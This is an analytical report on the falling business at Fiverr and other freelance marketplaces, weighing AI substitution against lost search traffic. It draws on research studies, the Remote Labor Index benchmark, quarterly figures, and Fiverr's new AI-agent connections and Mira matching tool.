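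These firms were already customers, so they didn't need Google to discover freelance marketplaces. The search explanation therefore doesn't fit Stevens's data well. But many of these firms would have stopped hiring freelancers by 2025 even without AI, for the ordinary reasons customers leave.

Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less, to separate the effect of AI from ordinary drift in spending. The heaviest users cut their freelance spending most and increased their AI spending most. For every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. Firms that had relied on freelancers moderately spent 30 cents more.

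The three-cent figure probably makes AI look too cheap. If a firm stopped hiring freelancers because a project had ended, the calculation still attributes the drop in spending to AI. This problem is worse for the heaviest users because Stevens selected them by their spending in a single quarter. A firm in the middle of an unusually large freelance project would qualify, and would then spend less regardless of AI. Stevens notes that this group was already spending more than usual in late 2021, before ChatGPT. He also couldn't count AI bought from Google or Microsoft, or the wages of staff who run the new tools. The evidence that firms moved money from freelancers to AI is stronger than the evidence on how much they saved.

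*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the longest record, covering 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It scores each freelancer by how much of the work in their job category a language model could do directly, then compares high scorers with low scorers before and after ChatGPT. Demand in the high-scoring categories fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

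Siddiq and Zhang focused more on how clients choose. They trained a statistical model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win in a quarter from the person's profile, credentials, past ratings and hourly rate, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT, information about a freelancer's skill and experience contributed 7.8% less in total in the most exposed categories, relative to a category with no exposure. The hourly rate contributed 1.1% more. Both shifts grew over time and were largest near the end of the period, so clients were still changing how they hired more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

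The 7% fall in demand may be an underestimate. Siddiq and Zhang collected their profiles in March 2026, so they missed freelancers who had already closed their accounts. If more people left in the exposed categories, the worst losses are missing from the data.

Counts of recent job posts suggest that small jobs are still disappearing. Huxiu cites figures from Vollna, a data firm that analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by a further 29.3%, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. These are raw counts with no comparison group, so a drop across nearly every category could come from a weak economy or from clients no longer finding Upwork through search. The steeper fall in entry-level projects fits the AI explanation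 better, but first-time clients with small jobs may also depend most on search.

### The Remote Labor Index

Studies of job posts show what clients did, but not whether AI could have done the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to test that directly in *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built the index from real freelance projects.

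They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each sample included the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the finished product. They started with 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after removing those they couldn't test fairly. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the average cost to $633.

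For each project, an AI agent receives the brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, the Chinese-developed Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included logos, advertisements, sound effects, written reports and simple interactive charts.

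Anthropic's Fable 5 has the latest score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, dates the new results to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The 16.1% score was earlier and covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) explained in *AI打工大排行* ("AI work rankings"). The 15.8% score corresponds to 38 of the full 240 projects.

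Some of the improvement came from a better set-up rather than smarter models. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. A business could use the same set-up, so the gain is still real.

Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects, but this doesn't rule out AI as the reason for Fiverr's losses, because the index tests much harder work than a $30 gig. Its designers went beyond writing and simple coding, where models were already fairly good. The jobs that AI could do even in 2025, such as logos, advertisements and reports, resemble the ones that Fiverr is now losing. The index's pass mark is also stricter than a small customer's. A café owner can ask an assistant for another version, and may accept a plainer result because it is free.

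The index may overstate AI's ability to do larger work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a whole occupation. Clients often don't know exactly what they want, and part of a freelancer's job is to find out by talking to them. The index leaves out projects that require this kind of conversation. The AI wasn't especially cheap either. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, while the median project had cost a human client $200.

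Long projects aren't necessarily safe from automation either, since the Center for AI Safety found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game.

### New work that AI creates

Kaufman replies that AI also gives people new reasons to hire. A shop that wants an AI agent to answer its phone needs somebody to connect the agent to the booking system and check that it doesn't promise discounts. Companies that couldn't afford an advertising agency can now order AI-made videos from a freelancer. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* similarly calls substitution by AI "real, but limited and transitional" and lists "AI agent" and "AI developer" among the three most popular AI searches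 on the platform.

Fiverr reports rapid growth for such work. On the July call, Kaufman said demand for AI video advertisements in the style of customers' own clips had risen by 265%, and search volume for AI mobile app development by 92%. The Jerusalem Post's *A 2,267% surge in demand for this profession* reports a 938% rise worldwide for Claude Code; the 2,267% figure is for Israel alone. Searches for ordinary video editing rose too, by 36%, which suggests that AI video isn't simply replacing human editors.

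Most of this "demand" consists of searches, which don't always lead to orders. The Jerusalem Post's figures come from Fiverr's Business Trends Index, which covers searches on the platform between November 2025 and April 2026, and several are identical to those Kaufman gave investors. Fiverr gave no starting numbers, so a 938% rise could take a service from 100 searches to about 1,000 or from 100,000 to more than a million. New services nearly always grow fast at first because they start near zero.

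Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell from $74.7 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $63.1 million a year later. At its take rates for the two periods, customers' orders fell from roughly $271 million to $226 million, a loss of $45 million in the quarter. The table shows how large each service would have had to be at the start to add $45 million a quarter by itself, assuming orders grew as fast as searches.

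| Service | Growth Fiverr reported | Starting orders needed per quarter | Share of all orders in Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video ads in the style of customers' clips | 265% | $17 million | 6% |
| AI mobile app development | 92% | $49 million | 18% |
| AI video ads | 63% | $71 million | 26% |
| AI voice agents | 49% | $92 million | 34% |
| AI website development | 39% | $115 million | 43% |

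These starting sizes are unlikely for such new services, except perhaps the first, and even 6% of the marketplace would be a lot for one style of video advertisement. If several services grew together, each could start smaller. But the $226 million already includes every AI video and voice agent that customers ordered that quarter, so losses elsewhere exceeded any gains by $45 million.

In August 2025, StockStory (2025) reported that AI agents, workflow automation and advanced coding had grown five- to tenfold on Fiverr in six months. Management was already predicting the return to growth that, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Revenue Climbs 15% on 'Surging Demand' for AI Expertise*, it would promise again in November, but it wasn't confident enough to include it in its forecast. Marketplace revenue in the same quarter of 2026 was 15.5% lower. The new services could still become large, but a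 year of very fast growth from a small base did not make up for the decline.

### What freelancers earn

Early on, freelancers on Upwork lost a larger share of their earnings than of their jobs. A writer who had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less was paid about 3% less per job. Hui and colleagues also found that the most experienced freelancers suffered most, although one might expect a good reputation to protect them.

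Siddiq and Zhang offer a likely explanation. If AI helps weaker freelancers produce work closer to that of the best, clients have less reason to pay extra for experience. In the exposed categories, freelancers with strong records lost part of their advantage in winning contracts, and demand moved towards those who charged less.

Huxiu reports, however, that entry-level projects shrank from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025, and that almost half of AI-related IT projects now ask for an expert. Clients may be choosing cheaper freelancers for ordinary work and giving the simplest tasks to AI, which would push down what experienced freelancers can charge and leave newcomers with fewer jobs on which to build a reputation.

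Freelancers who work with AI earn more on average, but much of the difference may come from the fields they work in. In June 2025, Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cited Upwork figures showing that earnings from AI jobs had risen 25% in a year and that people doing such jobs earned over 40% more per hour than others. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, made a fairer comparison. Within the same narrow category and month, posted hourly rates for AI-related jobs were only 1.5% higher, as Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports. The rates clients post aren't the same as the rates freelancers earn, but the wide gap between 40% and 1.5% suggests that AI work pays well largely because so much of it is in programming and other well-paid fields.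 If so, a copywriter who starts offering AI copywriting shouldn't expect a 40% raise.

But the AI-related jobs in that study were bigger, with fixed-price budgets about 52% higher and hourly contracts running to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe AI creates work, which makes their modest figure for hourly rates more credible.

Competition may already be pushing down what each AI job pays. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% from a year earlier, while the average income per contract fell 13%, according to Huxiu. Total income from these contracts would have risen about 65%. Because a marketplace takes a share of that total, it can profit even while freelancers earn less per contract on average.

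## What Fiverr's figures say about the two explanations

Regular customers can go straight to Fiverr's site or app, while people who have never used it usually arrive through a link. If lost search traffic is the main cause of the decline, most of the missing customers should therefore be first-time buyers. The losses should also appear in every category and at every project size, because a café owner who wants a menu translated and a manufacturer who wants new design software may both start with a web search.

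If AI is doing the work instead of freelancers, simple gigs should have lost the most orders, and returning buyers should be cutting back too. A shop that has bought twenty product descriptions from the same writer doesn't need search to find that writer again, but it may let an AI assistant write the next one. Larger projects should lose fewer orders, at least until AI can do those as well.

Either cause would keep away new buyers with small jobs, so their absence doesn't show which one is responsible. Evidence about returning customers and large projects would be more useful. Fiverr publishes little on either, but some calculations from its quarterly figures help.

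### Five quarters of decline

The first row below comes from the results Fiverr (2025) released in November 2025. The next three come from Fiverr's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, its first-quarter release (Fiverr, 2026) and its July release, and the last comes from Edgeman. Percentages show the change from a year earlier. The published buyer counts were 2.9 million for March 2026 and 2.4 million for September 2026, and the extra decimal place here is calculated from the other figures.

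| Quarter ending | Active buyers (past twelve months) | Spend per buyer (past twelve months) | Take rate (past twelve months) | Marketplace revenue (quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.30 million (−11.7%) | $330 (+11.7%) | 27.6% | $73.6 million (−2.0%) |
| December 2025 | 3.14 million (−13.6%) | $342 (+13.3%) | 27.7% | $71.5 million (−2.7%) |
| March 2026 | 2.91 million (−17.8%) | $356 (+15.4%) | 27.7% | $67.1 million (−13.6%) |
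| June 2026 | 2.68 million (−21.9%) | $368 (+15.6%) | 28.0% | $63.1 million (−15.5%) |
| September 2026 | 2.45 million (−25.8%) | $373 (+12.9%) | 28.2% | $55.4 million (−24.7%) |

In the last row, the number of buyers fell by 25.8% and average spending per buyer rose by 12.9%. Multiplying 0.742 by 1.129 gives 0.838, so GMV over the twelve months fell by about 16%, from roughly $1,088 million to $912 million. Marketplace revenue fell less, by about 14%, because Fiverr kept a slightly larger share of each order than the year before.

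The drop in the latest quarter alone was much steeper, at 24.7%, because the twelve-month figure still includes earlier, better quarters. Suppose a marketplace takes in $100 a quarter for a year and then $75 in the next quarter. Its twelve-month total falls from $400 to $375, or about 6%, although quarterly business is down 25%. If it keeps taking in $75 a quarter, the total will fall for another three quarters, to $300, even though business is no longer getting worse.

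Fiverr's marketplace revenue over the past twelve months was about $257 million. Even if the marketplace kept earning $55.4 million every quarter, the twelve-month total would fall to about $222 million by June 2027. Quarterly revenue would therefore show investors sooner than the buyer count whether the decline has stopped, since the buyer count may keep falling for months after business steadies.

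### Steady buyer losses and a sudden drop in revenue

Fiverr was losing buyers well before the slowdown that Kaufman dated to late June 2026. It had 3.73 million buyers in September 2024 and 3.30 million a year later. The count then fell by about 160,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and by roughly 230,000 in each of the next three quarters. The losses therefore sped up around the start of 2026, about six months before traffic slumped. Search may have contributed to the faster losses, since Google's AI answers were already common by then, but they began too early to be explained by anything that happened in June.

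Marketplace revenue fell by 12% between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with 1.5% between the same quarters of 2025. But the buyer count fell no faster in the summer than it had in the spring, which is a problem for the search explanation.

Between June and September, the buyer count gained everyone who placed their first order in at least a year and lost everyone whose last order was in the third quarter of 2025. A sudden shortage of newcomers would have started to lower the count at once, though the full effect would have taken a year to appear. When a regular customer stops ordering, Fiverr loses revenue immediately, but the customer can stay in the count for up to a year. The third-quarter figures look more like the result of existing customers ordering less.

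By a rough calculation from Fiverr's take rates, customers ordered about $45 million less in the second quarter than a year earlier, and about $70 million less in the third. If the extra $25 million drop had been entirely due to new buyers who never came, and who would each have spent $100, the buyer count should have fallen by about 250,000 more than it did.

The missing newcomers may have been bigger spenders, in which case there would be fewer of them. Unusually few old customers may also have dropped out of the count that quarter, which would have hidden a shortage of new ones. Existing customers use search engines too. Someone who bought a logo in March may search for "business card designer" in August instead of going straight to Fiverr. If an AI summary keeps that person from reaching the site, Fiverr loses the order but still counts the customer as an active buyer. So the steady count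 weakens the claim that Fiverr's summer problem was mainly a shortage of new customers, but it doesn't rule out Google as a cause.

### Why average spending rose

Rising spend per buyer is the most encouraging figure in the table and the easiest to misread, because the average also rises when low-spending buyers leave. Suppose eight buyers spend $100 a year each and two spend $1,000 each, for a total of $2,800 and an average of $280. If four of the small buyers leave, the remaining six spend $2,400, an average of $400. The average has risen 43% even though total sales have fallen 14% and no buyer is spending more.

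The same effect could account for the whole increase at Fiverr. Over the year to September 2026, its number of buyers fell by about 850,000 and the value of its orders fell by about $176 million. That is roughly $206 for each buyer lost, well below the $330 that the average buyer had been spending. If the buyers who left had each spent $206 a year and everyone else kept spending the same amount, the average would have risen from $330 to $373.

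Fiverr doesn't publish how much the departed customers used to spend. If they spent $100 each, their departure explains about $85 million of the lost orders, and the remaining customers must have cut their spending by about 9%. If they spent more than $206 each, the remaining customers increased their spending. These calculations are simplified, because people join and leave all the time, but they show that average spending per customer can rise even if regular customers cut back, as they would if AI were taking over some of their small jobs.

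Some customers did spend more. Fiverr reported that the value of transactions over $1,000 grew by 22.8% in 2025 and that the number of buyers spending more than $10,000 a year rose by 7%. On the July call, Levy-Dadon attributed the higher average to a shift in orders from small jobs to projects of at least $1,000, and didn't claim that the typical customer was buying more.

Fiverr also reported in its February letter that recent groups of new buyers were smaller than earlier ones but spent more per person in their first year. If Fiverr had lost search visitors of all kinds equally, each group would have shrunk without its average spending changing. The higher average suggests that the missing buyers were people with small jobs, which fits the AI explanation better. Fiverr described the change as a deliberate shift towards more complex work. Customers with small jobs may also rely more on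 free search results than customers with large jobs, so the higher average doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Where the losses fell

The losses up to June 2026 were very uneven. Orders for writing and translation fell by more than 24% over twelve months, while the value of programming projects over $1,000 rose by 34% and that of large graphics and design projects by 25%, according to Fiverr. Losing the same share of visitors in every category can't make one kind of work grow while another shrinks. Search could explain this pattern only if people looking for writers depended on Google far more than people looking for programmers.

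Fiverr's own choices probably added to the unevenness. Since February it had deliberately put less effort into small transactions, and by July it was removing freelancers whose simpler skills no longer attracted orders. Having fewer of these sellers means fewer simple orders, although removing them can't have reduced orders much if they had no customers left. CTech reported in July that Fiverr also intended to moderate its sales and marketing spending, and this turned out to be one of its largest sources of savings in the third quarter. Less advertising means fewer new customers, regardless of any change in traffic from Google.

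The figures by category cover the twelve months to June, so they include only the first days of the sudden summer slump. They are good evidence that AI contributed to the long decline before the slump, but they can't show what caused the slump itself.

### Did search slow the large projects?

Management's main evidence for the summer was the slowdown in large projects, with growth in programming and graphics in the mid-teens by October. However, the July and October growth rates may not measure the same thing. The July rates of 34% and 25% compared the value of orders over twelve months with the previous twelve months. Edgeman reports the October rate as year-over-year growth but doesn't say whether it covers twelve months or only the third quarter.

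If both figures cover twelve months, the slowdown was much worse than it sounds. Suppose large programming orders were the same in each of the four quarters to September 2025, then up 34% on the year in each of the next three. For the twelve-month rate to fall to 15% a quarter later, orders in that quarter would have to be about 42% lower than a year before. Large programming projects would then have shrunk faster than the marketplace as a whole, which doesn't fit well with management's statement that growth had slowed.

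The October figure more likely covers only the latest quarter. If so, comparing it with the July figure, an average of four quarters, doesn't show when growth slowed. Growth may already have fallen to 20% in the spring, before Kaufman noticed any trouble with traffic.

Growth in the number of clients completing projects over $1,000 may also have slowed before most of the summer's search trouble. Fiverr reported growth of 18% in April and 13% in July. This comparison is also imperfect, because the July figure covers twelve months and the April release doesn't state a period.

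The rise in large projects' share of completed orders, from 15% in June to 16% in September, also does little to show which of the two explanations is right. Total orders were shrinking, so both shares come to a little under $150 million a year.

Search could still be a cause of the slowdown, since Fiverr may well have lost clients with $5,000 projects because they never reached its site. But lower marketing spending could also explain the slowdown, as could AI agents starting to handle longer programming jobs. To show that search was responsible, Fiverr would have to report that fewer people visited its pages for large projects while visitors kept ordering at the usual rate.

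### How the emphasis moved from AI to search

Fiverr's explanation changed several times in 2026. In February it pointed to nervous small businesses and weak demand for freelancers. In April, when marketplace revenue was already down 13.6% from a year earlier, Fiverr referred to uncertain market conditions in its release and didn't blame AI or search. It kept its revenue forecast and raised the low end of its adjusted EBITDA forecast from $60 million to $64 million.

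In July the company named AI first and traffic second, and in its new forecast it cited "AI-related demand and traffic headwinds" along with continued weakness in the categories most exposed to automation. By October, Kaufman was emphasizing the funnel, the path from visitor to buyer.

Levy-Dadon's account changed less. In October she still ranked the decline in low-value work, which Kaufman had blamed on AI three months earlier, ahead of search as a reason for the lost buyers. Taken together, their statements on the two calls still make AI the main reason, even though Kaufman's best-known line from October is about the funnel.

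Fiverr may have had a good reason to change its emphasis. The long decline had mostly hit small jobs, but the summer slump affected the whole marketplace, so it was natural for the company to look at its traffic. But each explanation also suited the plan Fiverr was presenting at the time, which was the move into larger projects in July and the new connections to AI assistants in October. Those connections can bring back customers only if the customers still want to hire somebody.

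### Figures that would separate the causes

Fiverr's quarterly releases and shareholder letters omit the three figures that would help most in distinguishing the two explanations: visits by source, orders from new and returning buyers, and the conversion rate (the share of visits that lead to an order). The table shows how each figure should change depending on which cause accounts for most of the decline.

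| Figure | Search is the main cause | AI is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by source | Visits from unpaid search fall, while visits by people who type the address or open the app hold steady | Both kinds of visit fall, especially for simple gigs |
| Orders from new and returning buyers | New buyers account for most of the lost orders | Returning buyers also order fewer simple gigs |
| Conversion rate | Steady, or higher if casual visitors disappear first | Lower, if visitors compare a gig with a free AI version and leave |

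A drop in visits from search wouldn't by itself prove Kaufman right. People who make their logos with AI stop searching for logo designers, so Fiverr would lose those visits even if Google had changed nothing. Google tells website owners how often their pages appear in its results and how often people click on them. If Fiverr's logo pages appear as often as before, in the same positions, but get fewer clicks, the results page is probably the cause. If they appear less often because fewer people search for logo designers, demand has fallen.

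Conversion rates are harder to interpret because they could hold steady even while AI takes a lot of work from freelancers. Some customers will turn to AI before they visit Fiverr, and those who still come may be as ready to buy as ever. The only conversion figure Kaufman gave in July was an 8% improvement among new customers in a test, and he didn't give the starting rate. He first attributed the improvement to new software for registering business customers, then attributed it to a TikTok campaign when answering a question later in the call.

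Returning buyers would provide the clearest test. Fiverr could count how many people who ordered in the first half of 2024 ordered again within a year, and do the same for the buyers of early 2025. It would need to separate them by the kind of work they bought and whether they came back through a search engine. If people who go straight to the site still return for video production but have stopped ordering product descriptions, Google can't be the reason. If they order as much of everything as before, AI probably isn't replacing much of their work, and the search explanation becomes far more convincing. Fiverr already groups buyers by when they joined to report what they spend in their first year, so it should have most of the data.

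## How Fiverr is opening its marketplace to AI agents

Fiverr's new programming interfaces, command-line tools and MCP connections are meant for a change that Kaufman predicted in February 2026. PYMNTS's *Fiverr Says Humans Remain Essential as AI Influences Hiring* reports that he told analysts hiring decisions would "increasingly be influenced and in some cases initiated by AI agents". For example, an agent building an online shop might need a voice recording for an advertisement and start looking for a voice actor before the shop's owner has thought of hiring anyone.

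### The interfaces

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can send to another. With a public API, a company that helps people set up online shops could in principle show its customers Fiverr's logo designers without sending them to Fiverr's site. Command-line tools give similar access through typed commands. Programmers use them, as do coding agents such as Claude Code, which can run a command and read the result more easily than they can click through a web page.

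Fiverr is opening its marketplace to AI assistants through MCP. A company that uses this standard runs a server, a program that gives the assistant a list of tools, describes what each one does and specifies the information it needs. One tool might search for freelancers and need a job description and a budget. The assistant picks the tool that fits the user's request, fills in the details and gets the results back. Claude and ChatGPT both support MCP, so Fiverr can use much of the same work for both.

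Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* directory lets people add such connections to Claude, including ones for the office tools Asana and HubSpot. Someone who adds Fiverr probably knows the company already, so the connection may do more to bring back existing customers than to attract new ones.

An assistant can also read Fiverr's web pages without using any of these interfaces. Fiverr publishes a file of guidance for AI models, last updated on 9 July 2026. The company directs them to its public pages for service categories and for freelancers with a particular skill, and away from pages that require a login or are generated for a single search. It also asks them to emphasise fast delivery, flexible ways of hiring and its large number of freelancers. This is much like SEO, but for AI models. An assistant that follows the guidance can recommend a page and link to it, but the customer has to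 hire the freelancer on Fiverr's site.

Outside programmers have built their own connections to Fiverr. *MCP server for searching Fiverr gigs, sellers, and reviews*, a page in the public Python software library PyPI, describes an unofficial tool that extracts this information from Fiverr's web pages. The tool has to imitate an ordinary browser to get past the site's protection, and its developer warns that extracting data this way may break Fiverr's terms. Agents that use an official interface don't need to imitate a browser, and Fiverr decides what they can see.

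Edgeman's account of the October call includes no launch dates from Kaufman. Fiverr's July guidance file mentions neither an API nor an MCP connection, so the company probably opened them to the public between then and the end of October. The file may also have left them out. Upwork's app was available in ChatGPT by April.

### What an agent may do by itself

Hiring a freelancer involves searching, writing a brief, exchanging messages, placing an order and paying. Neither the guidance file nor Kaufman's remarks, as Edgeman reports them, specify which of these steps an agent may take without a person.

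Searching and drafting a brief are the easiest tasks to allow, because listings are public and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the buyer's time. Messages need more care, because they go out in the buyer's name and take up freelancers' time. If an agent sent the same brief to fifty freelancers, at least forty-nine of them would reply without getting the job. An order commits the buyer's money, so the buyer would normally have to sign in to Fiverr and give the agent permission first.

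The companies that run the assistants set limits too. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*, a task pauses for the user's review if an action requires approval. An agent might therefore collect candidates overnight but have to wait until morning for its user to approve an order.

Someone also has to judge the finished work. An agent can check that a video lasts 30 seconds, but the person who ordered it will usually want to watch it before accepting it.

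### Ordering a product video through an assistant

Suppose the owner of a small company is using ChatGPT to plan the launch of a coffee grinder. The owner asks it to find someone to make a 30-second product video for at most $400 within two weeks. The conversation already covers the grinder's features, its likely customers and the launch date. Fiverr's connection may differ in details, but a request over MCP generally works as follows.

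ChatGPT finds Fiverr's search tool among those available and sends it the type of work, the video's length, the budget and the deadline. Fiverr's systems compare the request with the catalogue and return a few freelancers, each with a price, a delivery time and a rating. ChatGPT shows them in the conversation and may add that one has filmed kitchen appliances before and another would need a grinder sent by post.

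The owner asks a question or two and chooses a gig. If the connection allows orders, ChatGPT asks for confirmation and passes the order to Fiverr. If it doesn't, the owner follows a link to the gig and pays there. Either way, Fiverr would hold the money until the owner accepts the video, as it does for any order. Kaufman said Fiverr's economic model was the same for its AI integrations, so the company should keep its usual share, about $113 of the $400.

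An owner who starts from a search engine has more to do. After typing "product video freelancer" and passing the ads, the owner opens a Fiverr category page, narrows a long list by price and delivery time, reads several gigs, and explains the grinder from scratch to each freelancer who looks suitable. The owner may give up at any step. But each page also gives Fiverr a chance to sell something else and a freelancer with few reviews a chance to be noticed.

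The owner also has to know what to look for when searching. According to The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026), Upwork's customers used to need a fairly clear idea of the type of professional they wanted, but an assistant can help them work it out in the same conversation. The grinder's owner might have asked only how to launch a product and learned from the answer that a video would help.

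Ranking near the top matters much more when an assistant shows only a few freelancers. Someone ranked twentieth on a category page still gets some visitors, but would get none from an assistant that lists only three people. Upwork tells its freelancers that ChatGPT shows a curated list and that paying to boost a profile has no effect on that list. If Fiverr adopts the same rule, freelancers will have less reason to buy Fiverr Ads as orders move to assistants. They will also have a reason to write their gig descriptions for AI models, as they once did for search engines.

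### Mira

Mira, Fiverr's AI "headhunter", turns the buyer's brief into a project scope, which sets out what the freelancer will deliver, before it proposes anyone. If the grinder's owner writes only "a video for our new product", a freelancer can't tell who will write the script, whether to film or animate, or how many versions the owner expects. A freelancer who guesses wrong will lose money or disappoint the client. Settling these points first makes it possible to set a sensible price and look for someone with the right skills.

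Buyers who use Mira describe the job and receive a suggestion, as they might from a recruitment agency, instead of picking a ready-made gig. The extra effort is much easier to justify for a $3,000 website than for a $30 edit.

Fiverr had tried parts of this before. In 2023 it introduced Neo, a chat tool that recommended freelancers to buyers who described what they needed. It also offered an AI tool that expanded a few details into a full project description, at first only for buyers working with agencies or with the vetted freelancers in its Pro tier. Fiverr Go, launched in 2025, was aimed more at freelancers, who could train an AI model on their own work and sell what it produced, or have an AI assistant answer buyers' messages.

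### The matching system

Mira presumably relies on the matching system that Kaufman had described to investors in July. That system includes a knowledge graph, which records clients, freelancers, the scope of the work and orders, along with the connections between them. A keyword search for "product video" finds gigs that contain those words. With the graph, software can also look for freelancers who have completed similar orders for similar companies, even if they describe their work differently.

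Another part tries to identify what freelancers can do. A gig describes what the freelancer wants to sell, so it may leave out useful skills or exaggerate others. Kaufman called the new method "live talent skill extraction". "Live" suggests that it keeps up with freelancers' recent activity rather than relying on an old profile, but he didn't say which records it uses.

Fiverr has also developed a graph neural network, a type of AI model that learns from connected data. In a typical design, a list of numbers represents each client, freelancer and order. The network updates each list over several rounds, each time combining it with the lists of its neighbours in the graph. After one round, a freelancer's numbers reflect the orders that person has completed. After two, they also reflect the clients who placed those orders, and after three, the other orders those clients have placed.

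Engineers train such a network on past orders with known outcomes. They adjust its calculations until it tends to give high scores to pairs of clients and freelancers who worked well together, and low scores to pairs whose orders were cancelled. It can then score many freelancers for a new request and suggest those with the highest scores. Because there is little data on freelancers who have never had an order, the method may favour established ones. Skill extraction could partly make up for this if it also works for newcomers.

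### The July tests

In July Fiverr reported separate tests of the skill extraction and the graph neural network. The skill extraction test covered more than 450 mismatches, where the freelancer's skills evidently didn't match what the buyer needed. Kaufman said the new method had resolved "as high as 58%" of them, or about 260. Fiverr's shareholder letter gave the 58% without the words "as high as". It also described the method as already in initial deployment, while Kaufman said on the call that its development had only recently begun.

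Because the method was tested on mismatches, the results don't include how often it would reject a good match. Suppose 450 of every 10,000 conversations are mismatches and the method catches 58% of them, or 261. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 9,550, it prevents about 478 good matches, more than the 261 bad ones it catches. Fiverr would need to test the method on ordinary conversations to find out whether buyers are better off overall.

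The other test compared the graph neural network with the model Fiverr was already using in a service it calls Dynamic Matching. Cancellations were 7% lower with the new network. Fiverr probably meant a relative fall. In that case, if 10% of orders had previously been cancelled, the rate would drop to 9.3%, or seven fewer cancellations per 1,000 orders. That would be a useful improvement, but a difference that small could arise by chance in a short test. At those rates, Fiverr would need roughly 28,000 orders under each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It called the tests initial and didn't say how many orders they included.

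The comparison is sensible because both models do the same job in the same service. It would be a fair test if Fiverr split the orders between them at random, as is common for this kind of change, but Fiverr didn't say whether it did.

Fiverr is also building software to assess completed projects. In initial tests it reached a precision of up to 91% and covered more than 84% of completed projects. Precision is the share of the software's positive findings that are correct. If it looks for poor work, for example, up to 91 of every 100 projects it flags are poor, but the figure doesn't show how many poor projects it misses. Kaufman said the system would help connect the marketplace to businesses' AI agents. An agent putting together an advertising campaign has to check that the video is usable before it buys airtime, and reliable assessment software would let it do that without asking a person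 each time.

### Mira's first results

Kaufman's October figures for Mira were better than those from the July tests. A Mira introduction led to an order as often as a standard conversation on Fiverr, and the median order was five times larger. Cancellations were about a quarter lower for buyers' first Mira matches.

Larger orders account for almost all of the gain in value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 ordinary conversations lead to 100 orders of $60 each, and buyers cancel 12. The remaining 88 are worth $5,280. If 1,000 Mira introductions also lead to 100 orders, but at $300 each and with only nine cancellations, the remaining 91 are worth $27,300. At $60 an order, the lower cancellation rate would have added only about 3%.

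Order size is also the result that depends most on who uses Mira. A buyer who needs a $30 edit can order it in a minute and has little reason to consult a headhunter, while a company with a complicated project has more. If 900 of 1,000 buyers want a $60 job, 100 want a $300 job and only the second group chooses Mira, its median order will be five times the other buyers' even though nobody is spending more than before. Only randomly assigning buyers to Mira would rule this out, and Edgeman's account of the call doesn't mention Fiverr doing so. Until Fiverr reports such a test, the fivefold difference is better evidence that Mira attracts buyers with larger jobs than that it gets buyers to spend more.

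A typical Mira order, though five times larger than an ordinary one, is probably still smaller than the projects Fiverr most wants, which it counts as high-value from $1,000. Fiverr hasn't said what the median ordinary order is worth, but it would have to be at least $200 for Mira's to reach that threshold. That seems unlikely when the average buyer spends $373 a year.

Buyers usually hesitate longer over large orders, so the equal conversion rate may mean that Mira, whose orders are larger, removes some of their doubts. But Mira's rate counts only buyers it introduced to a freelancer, and leaves out any who gave up while describing their project. Buyers with equally vague ideas who message a freelancer directly are counted in the ordinary rate, so the comparison may overstate Mira's relative success.

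The fall in cancellations is harder to attribute to the type of buyer, because Kaufman said in July that skill mismatches were a major cause of cancelled high-value orders. If larger orders do fail more often, Mira achieved its lower rate with more difficult projects. However, larger projects can run for weeks, compared with a few days for a small gig, so some of Mira's may still have been under way when Fiverr counted, and buyers could still have cancelled them.

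The graph neural network reduced cancellations by only 7% in its own test. If Mira uses that network, most of Mira's larger reduction must come from something else, such as clearer scopes or more committed buyers. Clearer scopes would be a real benefit that Fiverr could extend to many more customers.

### The expansion planned for 2027

Fiverr plans to expand Mira in 2027, but only to some customer interactions. The company eventually wants Mira to help buyers from the first conversation through to managing the order, including on phones. Starting with some customers makes sense because people who want a small, standard job can already order one quickly.

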